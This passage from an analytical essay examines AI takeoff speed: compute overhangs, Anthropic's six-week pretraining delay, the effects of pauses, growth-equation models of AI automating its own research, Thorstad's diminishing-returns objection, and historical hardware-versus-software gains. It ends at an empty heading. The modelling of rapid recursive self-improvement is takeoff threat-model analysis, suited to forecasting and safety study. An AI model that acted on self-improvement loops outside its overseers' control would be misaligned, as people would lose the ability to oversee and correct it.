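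Nuclear weapons fit the late, abrupt pattern better. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first atomic bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful. Grace lists several possible causes, including a newly discovered source of energy, the need for a critical mass, and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. She also suggests that by the time people understood the weapon was possible, it was already well worth building on a huge scale.

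### Copies would wait for experiments too

Research has serial bottlenecks, so some of the effort of extra copies would be wasted. Economists often describe this loss with a duplication exponent, λ. Multiplying research effort by n multiplies the rate of progress by n^λ, so no effort is wasted when λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, 1,024 copies make progress only 32 times as fast as one copy. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen wrote a post on a similar question, and in the discussion of it Greenblatt adopted an exponent of 0.7 from Davidson's model. With that exponent, 1,024 copies make progress 128 times as fast as one.

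A 32-fold gain is abrupt relative to one researcher, since it fits ten years of that person's progress into less than four months, but the world already has many researchers. If 1,000 people are working on AI and the copies are no better than they are, 1,024 copies roughly double the workforce. With λ = 0.5, research then goes about 42% faster, which is hardly an explosion. For an abrupt change, the overhang has to be large compared with the existing research community. The 20 million artificial researchers that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's chips would outnumber 5,000 human researchers by 4,000 to one, and with the same exponent, research would go about 63 times faster.

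The owners could avoid much of this loss by running fewer AIs at higher speed, but only until experiments became the bottleneck. If fixed-speed experiments take up a tenth of a research project's time, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast.

It therefore matters why the software is late. Someone who blames slow experiments can consistently expect AI to arrive late and then improve gradually, the outcome Sandberg thought hard to defend, because the AIs would also have to wait for experiments. That expectation is harder to defend for someone who thinks the delay comes from people failing to have the right ideas, because fast and numerous AIs might have them much sooner.

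### Hardware may stop piling up

The number of copies grows with the delay only while computing keeps getting cheaper. If prices halve every two years but stop falling four years after hardware becomes good enough, a budget that would have run one copy at the start will run four, whether the software takes another year or another fifty.

The compute available to AI developers has recently grown faster than falling prices alone would allow. Greenblatt estimated that it grew about fourfold a year, including gains from better chips and higher spending. Some of this growth came from taking over factory capacity that had served other products. Greenblatt and Mallen estimated that AI used around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading contract chip maker. Taking over the rest would allow less than sevenfold growth, or not quite three doublings. After that, faster growth would need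 new factories, which take years to build.

A slowdown in hardware makes a late, smooth path to advanced AI more plausible. But existing chips would remain, so a large training run or a much more efficient method could still make its arrival abrupt.

### A worked example

Made-up probabilities can illustrate how much the date of arrival should affect expectations of smooth progress. Suppose that hardware and software are equally likely to be the limit. If hardware is the limit, human-level AI has an 80% chance of coming early and an 80% chance of coming smoothly. If software is the limit, it has an 80% chance of coming late and only a 30% chance of coming smoothly. Suppose also that once the limit is known, the date gives no further information about smoothness.

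Before learning anything about the date, the chance of a smooth arrival is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

If AI comes early, there is an 80% chance that hardware was the limit, so the chance of a smooth arrival is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

If AI comes late, the chance that hardware was the limit falls to 20%, and the result is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

So a person with these beliefs who becomes convinced that AI will arrive late should lower the probability of a smooth arrival from 55% to 40%. That is a real change, but a late and smooth arrival is still quite possible. It had a 20% chance before the person became convinced, and 12 of those 20 percentage points come from cases in which software is the limit and the arrival is smooth anyway.

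Smoothness is 30 percentage points more likely with an early arrival than with a late one. This is the product of two gaps. A hardware limit is 60 points more likely with an early arrival than with a late one, and smoothness is 50 points more likely under a hardware limit than under a software limit. If either gap is small, the arrival date is only weak evidence about smoothness. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

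| Assumption changed | Smooth overall | Smooth if early | Smooth if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 70% | 40% |
| Software-limited AI has a 60% chance of being smooth | 70% | 76% | 64% |
| Hardware-limited AI has a 50% chance of being smooth | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Hardware-limited AI is as likely to be late as early | 55% | 66% | 49% |
| Both 80% chances about the date become 60% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
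| Hardware has an 80% chance of being the limit | 70% | 77% | 55% |

Someone persuaded by Christiano, or by the serial bottleneck, would use something like the 60% in the second row, and the argument would then have much less effect on their confidence. The third row is for someone who expects a large training run to leave spare hardware even if AI comes early, and who is therefore less confident in a smooth path whatever the date. Someone who thinks hardware progress is likely to stall has a reason to use the fourth row, because AI could then be late for lack of compute.

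The assumption that the date gives no further information is probably wrong, and correcting it would strengthen the argument. When software is the limit, a longer delay leaves a bigger hardware overhang. If the chance of a smooth arrival in that case is 50% when AI is early and 25% when it is late, the overall chance stays at 55%, but the chances given early and late arrival move further apart, to 74% and 36%. A section of Christiano's essay headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress" suggests another connection. If weak AI is useful enough to make the path smooth, it also speeds up research and brings human-level AI sooner. Early arrival and a smooth path would then tend to go together even without spare hardware.

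### Speeding up software or slowing down hardware

If a late arrival is more dangerous because it is abrupt, people might want to develop AI sooner, while hardware is scarce. Sandberg considered this in *Why early singularities are softer* but presumed it would be very hard, since somebody would already have removed the software obstacles if it were easy. He also considered slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to. He also suggested working harder on brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it in detail. He expected hardware to limit emulation, and thought the work might give AI researchers insights they lacked. But if neuroscience became the obstacle, spare hardware would accumulate for emulations as well.

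The overhang argument leaves out that hurrying gives people less time to make AI safe. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superhuman AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. He calls both numbers very uncertain. On his figures, building AI ten years sooner adds about ten percentage points of risk, so hurrying is worthwhile only if the smaller overhang removes more than ten. McAleese also lists an overhang among the things that could make delay more dangerous, but this doesn't show which effect is larger.

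In 2023, OpenAI used the overhang argument to defend an early date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that is generally smarter than humans. Its strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, says that many people at the company think short timelines and a slow takeoff are the safest combination, and that a shorter timeline makes a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a more detailed case, including the objection that a moratorium on large training runs would enlarge the overhang because hardware would keep improving until the moratorium ended. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* is more suspicious of OpenAI, and compares the statement to an oil company's promise to follow environmentalists' advice once climate change becomes a real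 threat.

The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. OpenAI also didn't apply the argument in only one direction. In the same statement, it suggested that leading developers may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. If such a limit also reduced how many chips developers bought, it would slow AI without necessarily leaving a stockpile of unused chips.

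### Does a pause build an overhang?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a ban on all progress in AI capabilities that ends completely after five years. Hardware would improve during the ban, so developers could train much larger systems than before as soon as it ended. Safety researchers would have had less time with the most advanced models, and the public would have had less time to get used to each level of ability. The post concedes that if this were certain to happen, it might be better not to pause.

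The post then looks for precedents in other technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines, and finds none. A later comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* allows that land speed records may be a partial precedent, though the fast progress did not last. The lack of precedents is only mild evidence, because work on few technologies has stopped for years and then resumed. A reader on the AI Impacts blog also pointed out that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, which stops when work on the technology stops. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

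If the price of compute halves every two years, the same budget buys 5.7 times as much after a five-year pause. At the fourfold annual growth Greenblatt described, that is about 15 months of ordinary growth arriving at once. The first training runs after the pause would be a shock, but developers would still be nearly four years behind where they would have been. To catch up fully, they would have to keep buying compute at the old pace throughout the ban. They would then end the ban with 1,024 times as much compute as they started with, much of it bought for models they were forbidden to train.

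People disagree sharply about whether anyone would keep buying chips during a pause in AI development. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats the supply of hardware as sensitive to demand from leading AI developers, so a pause would slow hardware growth too. A critic in the comments calls this implausible, since video games paid for the early development of these chips and people would still want more of them to run existing models. Both effects could be real. Games and existing models would sustain some spending on chips, but it is hard to believe that they would justify quadrupling the supply every year.

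The post also separates two claims that people often make together. An overhang might make a pause harmful on balance, or it might only make the pause less useful than its length suggests. The arithmetic above supports the second, weaker claim. The stronger one requires showing that the jump at the end does more harm than the extra years do good.

### A six-week delay

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reported a real but much smaller delay. The company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it did so mainly to gain time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race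 where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down.

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining probably matters more for security than for the date of advanced AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, around 6% of the six weeks, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and AI systems could keep improving methods and existing models during the pause. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)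 wondered whether the company would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway.

When a company restricts one use of its chips, it tends to put them to other uses. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure systems after early signs that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of processors assigned to Astra fell by 59.2% over the following week. About 85% of the processors taken from Astra went to other models, and total use barely changed.

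A six-week delay also creates hardly any overhang. If compute prices halve every two years, a fixed budget buys about 4% more compute after six weeks. Even if a developer's compute quadruples every year, it grows by only 17% in that time.

Anthropic's other new measure may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that applying this wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day wait to the AI Futures Project's model and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited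 because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

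## Mathematical models of AI improving its own software on fixed hardware

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's software research and the company never gets another chip. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the number of artificial researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

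In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show how progress can fizzle out. A single AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers required triples while the number of AIs only doubles.

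If each doubling takes only 50% more work than the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. The AIs finish them in 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and each later doubling is shorter still.

### The growth equation

Most models of this process use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

A is software quality, for example how many copies of a given AI a fixed amount of compute can run, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research effort, the number of human or AI researchers working at one time. λ is the duplication exponent, which is below 1 when some of the extra effort is wasted. β is idea difficulty, which sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

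Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software:

growth rate = δ·E^λ·A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. With β = 1, every doubling of software takes twice as long as the one before. Human researchers can keep software growing at a steady rate only if their numbers keep growing too. For the growth rate to stay constant, the gain from extra researchers has to cancel the loss from harder ideas, which means

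λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A)

Software then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio, called the returns to research effort (r), is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles.

Full automation makes E depend on A. Chan and colleagues consider two ways in which this can happen. If researchers halve the compute needed to run an AI, the same chips run twice as many copies, so E doubles whenever A does. If they instead halve the compute needed to train an AI, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips. Chan and colleagues then assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

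growth rate = δ·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of software rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

The toy model is a special case with λ = 1, since two AIs write exactly twice as many papers as one. Each doubling takes 2^β times as much work as the one before.

| Growth in work per doubling | β | r | Months for the first three doublings |
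|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.58 | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 1.71 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 |

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, which are averages of historical estimates from three fields of AI research. These values make r about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes about 4.5 months, because software improvements currently double the efficiency of training at that rate.

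The difference between the exponents, λ − β, is 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold speed-up takes

log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings

Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

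Over those nine doublings, software improves 512-fold. Taken separately, the extra difficulty of finding ideas would make progress about 550 times slower, and the larger workforce would make it about 6,200 times faster. Together they make it about 11 times faster. Because this result is a ratio of two large numbers, small errors in the exponents change it a lot.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from a past period of steady growth, so λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505 would fit as well as the original pair. With these halved exponents, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up takes 17 doublings, or about 32 months. Software would have to improve about 130,000-fold by then, so it would be more likely to reach some limit first than with the original exponents.

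If λ is 0.84 and β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.83. Each doubling then takes 12.5% longer than the last, and the ninth takes nearly a year.

| λ | β | r | Doublings | Total time | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 9 | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 17 | 32 months | 10 times as fast |
| 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 9 | 68 months | about a third as fast |

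The estimate of λ = 1.40 is hard to accept because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. The supply of compute grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. If the ratio is right but λ can't exceed 1, the 32-month figure is more believable than the 17-month one. If β is right instead, setting λ to 1 lowers r to about 0.99, and progress would continue at almost exactly its present pace.

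Chan and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Economists have checked equations like this against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the example. The equation also omits limits on experiment compute and data.

The example is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace. A company that automated its research would probably gain a very large workforce at once, so its first doubling could take much less than 4.5 months.

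### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Chan and colleagues' example, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. On a graph, the curve for A approaches a vertical line at the 19-month mark, called a vertical asymptote. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, but in the model most of the improvement happens just before the end. The first nine doublings take 17 months, and all the rest together take less than two.

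Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this shape is much harder to produce than the usual equation suggests. With full automation, the equation has the form

dA/dt = K·A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

and K is a constant. When p = 1, A grows exponentially. Any value above 1, such as the 1.39 in the example, produces a vertical asymptote. In this equation, growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite at some date.

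Under other equations, the software level A grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. This happens if software grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues. It also happens if dA/dt = A·log(A), where the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

Such equations would have little practical use if improvements fed back into research instantly. In practice, somebody has to develop and train a better AI before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. If A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it, its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows very fast, but only a few generations fit into any year, so it never becomes infinite. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after a single generation time.

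An asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If generations last four months, two months, one month and so on, infinitely many fit into eight months, and even a fixed improvement per generation produces an asymptote. If the length of the nth generation falls only in proportion to 1/n, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote, however much each generation adds.

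The delay also matters for improvements that are far from infinite. Suppose artificial researchers find ideas continuously but become more productive only every three months, when a newly trained model replaces the old one. With λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and the same starting pace, the 512-fold improvement takes about 27 months instead of 17. That would still be very fast by historical standards.

Companies can shorten the loop by training an existing model further or giving it better tools, without starting again. Eth and Davidson also point out that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the company can make each run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

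Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools, but they affect a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would soon run out of improvements. If the generation time has a minimum and each generation improves software by the same proportion, progress would accelerate while AI took over the research and shortened the loop. It would then continue exponentially at a much higher rate and eventually level off near some limit.

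*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar speed limit. In its model, a small improvement raises research productivity one development cycle later, but further progress also gets harder. The ratio of these two effects is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When it is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. If it is 2 and a cycle takes three months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every three months, no matter how much research the company does. The number can fall back below 1 as ideas run out, which would end the acceleration.

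Burtsev's model also allows several companies to accelerate together when none of them could do so alone. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 further improvements in total, which is above the threshold of 1 that neither company reaches by itself. Published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs could all spread improvements between companies in this way.

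### How much progress would fit into a year

Progress in a model can accelerate but reach a limit before much has changed, so acceleration alone doesn't determine the size of an explosion. Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to estimate that size in the Forethought paper that supplied the range for how far software could still improve. They simulate software progress after full automation, with compute held constant.

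Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with a jump in the speed of software progress, as the company gets 30 AIs in place of each human researcher, each equally capable but thinking 30 times as fast. Research also needs compute for experiments, which doesn't grow. Because the model gives thinking and experiments equal weight, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Software progress becomes about 15 times as fast in total.

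Davidson and Houlden compare this with the guesses of five AI researchers, who thought such a workforce would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. In the simulation, the initial speed-up for software ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden chose a fairly low median because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

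After the jump, the pace depends on r. Davidson and Houlden's median values are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, and halving the effect of λ to allow for fixed experiment compute gives

r = (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.2

They reach this value by adjusting a historical estimate of 1.4. They raise it to about 4 because past data leave out some improvements in capability, then lower it to 1.2 because the number of chips would no longer be growing and software would be closer to its limits. Several of these adjustments are rough judgements, and each is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. In the simulation, r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6.

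At the median, progress hardly accelerates after the initial jump. Each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last, compared with 24% less in Chan and colleagues' example. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily, reaching zero when software can improve no further. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings.

The initial jump is therefore the more important assumption. If software progress stays eight times as fast for a year, the company makes as much software progress in that year as it would in eight years at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so they count this as four years of AI progress. To make ten years of AI progress in one year, software progress would have to average 20 times the recent rate.

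| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Chance that it takes one year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-2, which produced mostly rambling text, and the first version of ChatGPT. A similar advance within a year, starting from AI that already matches the best human researchers, would be abrupt by most standards. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in a year without a radically new approach to AI.

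How far software can improve is the most speculative part. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning, so matching human learning would make training 10,000 times as efficient. They then guess that the best possible software could be 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient as the brain, partly because people learn from little data for the size of their brains, and much of that data is irrelevant to their jobs. But the largest measured gain they cite for any one level of performance is about a hundredfold, so most of their range is far beyond what has been observed.

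The percentages apply to the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose, and the two say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". The broad result was the same in two variations, one in which companies have to retrain their models and another in which AI takes over research gradually. The simulation leaves out pauses for safety checks or for people to understand what the AIs have done, which would slow progress, and growth in compute, which would speed it up.

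### When people still do some of the work

The models so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

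Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. AI can do some of them and people do the rest, and extra work on one task does little to make up for missing work on another. Better software increases both the share of tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, and the amount of that work each chip gets through, which he calls efficiency. A software intelligence explosion requires both to rise fast enough.

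If only AI's efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half of the research tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises output to at most about six times what the human team could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times. Output can keep growing past these limits only if AI keeps learning to do more of the remaining tasks.

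If only capability improves, the company runs out of artificial workers. Suppose it has 5,000 human researchers, and its chips can do as much work as another 20,000. Teaching the AI more tasks lets the company use the artificial workers for more of its research, but the company's total output can't exceed that of 25,000 people.

Each condition has its own r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by that of the second gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

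To measure capability, Tadepalli uses time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. He gets a return of 3.45, well above what an explosion requires.

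The inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he doesn't treat it as the probability of an explosion because he thinks data about past AI development are too noisy to support a precise one. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of draws. The recent rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all other inputs combined. Both conditions held in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

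The capability result looks less secure than the figure of 3.45 makes it seem. It relies on the lengths of 96 METR tasks, mostly in software, and assumes that AI research consists of similar tasks, which AI automates from shortest to longest. But choosing which idea to pursue may take a good researcher an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. On the other hand, the model counts an AI with better judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, which may understate how much such an AI would help.

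In his model, humans always do some of the research, but progress can still accelerate if their share of the work shrinks quickly enough.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly find that bottlenecks don't stop growth from becoming infinite if automation advances fast enough. They model the whole economy. Research in each sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This is not an estimate for software alone, because the rest of the economy contributes to the acceleration.

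### The objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects the idea that AI will quickly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first, and the deeper ones that remain are harder to catch. In this comparison, an AI that takes over the research still has only the harder discoveries left to make.

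One of his examples is drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Another comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry maintained Moore's law only by spending far more on research.

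The growth equation already includes diminishing returns, as Thorstad acknowledges some earlier models do. The parameter β represents them, and an explosion requires only that they be weaker than the growth in the workforce. In the chip example, if capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the 18-fold increase in research effort was about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5 even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's estimates of r, which are about 7 for computing hardware over a longer period and about 5 for AI chips.

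Those values are probably too high for a comparison with AI researchers working on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that the chip industry's research spending included equipment as well as staff, and r is lower when only the number of researchers grows. Davidson and Houlden note that returns fall more steeply in most other fields than in software. Bloom and colleagues' evidence leaves an explosion possible but doesn't make it likely.

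The difficulty of improving a single product may not determine how hard research becomes overall. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a case in which each product gets harder to improve, but businesses move on to new products that are easier to improve. Something similar could happen in AI if a new learning method made easy gains available again.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. Ord replies to such claims that the result depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad's argument is even weaker when software improvement means running more copies, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies regardless of how intelligence is measured.

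Thorstad's stronger point is that rapid growth may not last. Even if r is above 1 when AI first takes over research, it may not stay there while software improves by many orders of magnitude. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall, but see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. Neither side has direct evidence of where it lies. Thorstad thinks those who predict such extraordinary growth have to supply the evidence, which seems fair for predictions of AI far beyond any human.

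A smaller explosion, such as three years of progress in one year, would need much less. It could happen even if growth soon slowed, and the initial jump in the workforce could produce most of the progress. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is only 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months.

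## What historical records say about hardware and software gains

Models of AI improving its own software require estimates of how fast software has been improving and how strongly that improvement responds to research effort. Researchers estimate both from records of past performance, which give a rough idea of the speed but much less information about the effect of effort.

### Splitting a record into shares

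Suppose one year's best image classifier takes 10^19 operations to train to a certain accuracy, and a year later a new design reaches the same accuracy with 4 × 10^18. Software has become 2.5 times as efficient in a year, and extra hardware can't explain the gain because the new classifier took less computation to train.

Developers usually use such a gain to build a better model instead of a cheaper one. If software becomes 2.5 times as efficient and a developer also uses four times as much compute, the resulting model is about as good as one built with the old software and ten times the compute. Because the two gains multiply, their shares of the total are calculated with logarithms. Software's share here is log(2.5)/log(10), or 40%, and hardware's is 60%. The hardware share includes both better chips and more money spent on chips.

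One way to apply this to real records is to pick a level of performance and plot how much compute each new model needed to reach it. Few models reach exactly the same level, so this method can give implausible results. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would make software 240 million times as efficient in a year. The alternative is to fit one equation relating performance, compute and date to all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the result depends on the equation.

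The answer also depends on which computers serve as the reference. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* describes two ways to compare an old chess program with a new one. A tester can run the new program on less of the old hardware until it only just wins, or run the old program on more of the new hardware until it catches up. In the post's hypothetical example, the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware, a hundredfold gain, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware, a 10,000-fold gain. Programmers write for the computers they have, so an old program may make poor use of a much bigger computer.

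### Six fields before 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records from logic puzzles, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. She concluded that software gains had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, which means software accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total.

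Grace's chess records cover about four decades, in which the best programs gained around 50 Elo points a year. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 65% of the time. To find hardware's share, Grace needed to know how many points faster processors add. A rule of thumb on chess forums was 60 points for each doubling of processor speed, but test results from one rating list showed only 0 to 30. If processors double in speed every two years, the rule of thumb implies that hardware contributed 30 of the 50 points a year, and the test results imply at most 15. Grace's estimate that hardware brought about half of the progress is reasonable given very noisy data.

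That rating list, kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, also shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of hardware and software. All of its progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. The association had just moved to computers with faster processors and four times as many cores, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had just taken the lead. Grace could tell that both changes had contributed because ratings also jumped on two other lists that had kept the same hardware, though by about 120 points less.

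Progress in the other fields varied widely. Programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems compete on fixed hardware, and improved by only 5–15% a year. At 10% a year, a doubling takes about seven years. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Grace warns that people drew attention to this case because progress had been fast, so it is weak evidence about a typical field. She could not work out how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware and how much from software. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousandfold.

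Grace found that improvement was usually incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, which is some evidence against sudden jumps from new software. But a smooth average can hide jumps on individual problems. In one collection of satisfiability problems, the best program of 1994 failed to solve one puzzle in 3,000 seconds, but in 1996 a program solved it in 0.21 seconds. Faster processors could not have made that much difference in two years. The researcher who compiled the collection had chosen problems that showed off the field's progress, so such cases may be rare. They still matter for AI if its effects depend more on a few particular abilities than on average ability.

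### Language models from 2012 to 2023

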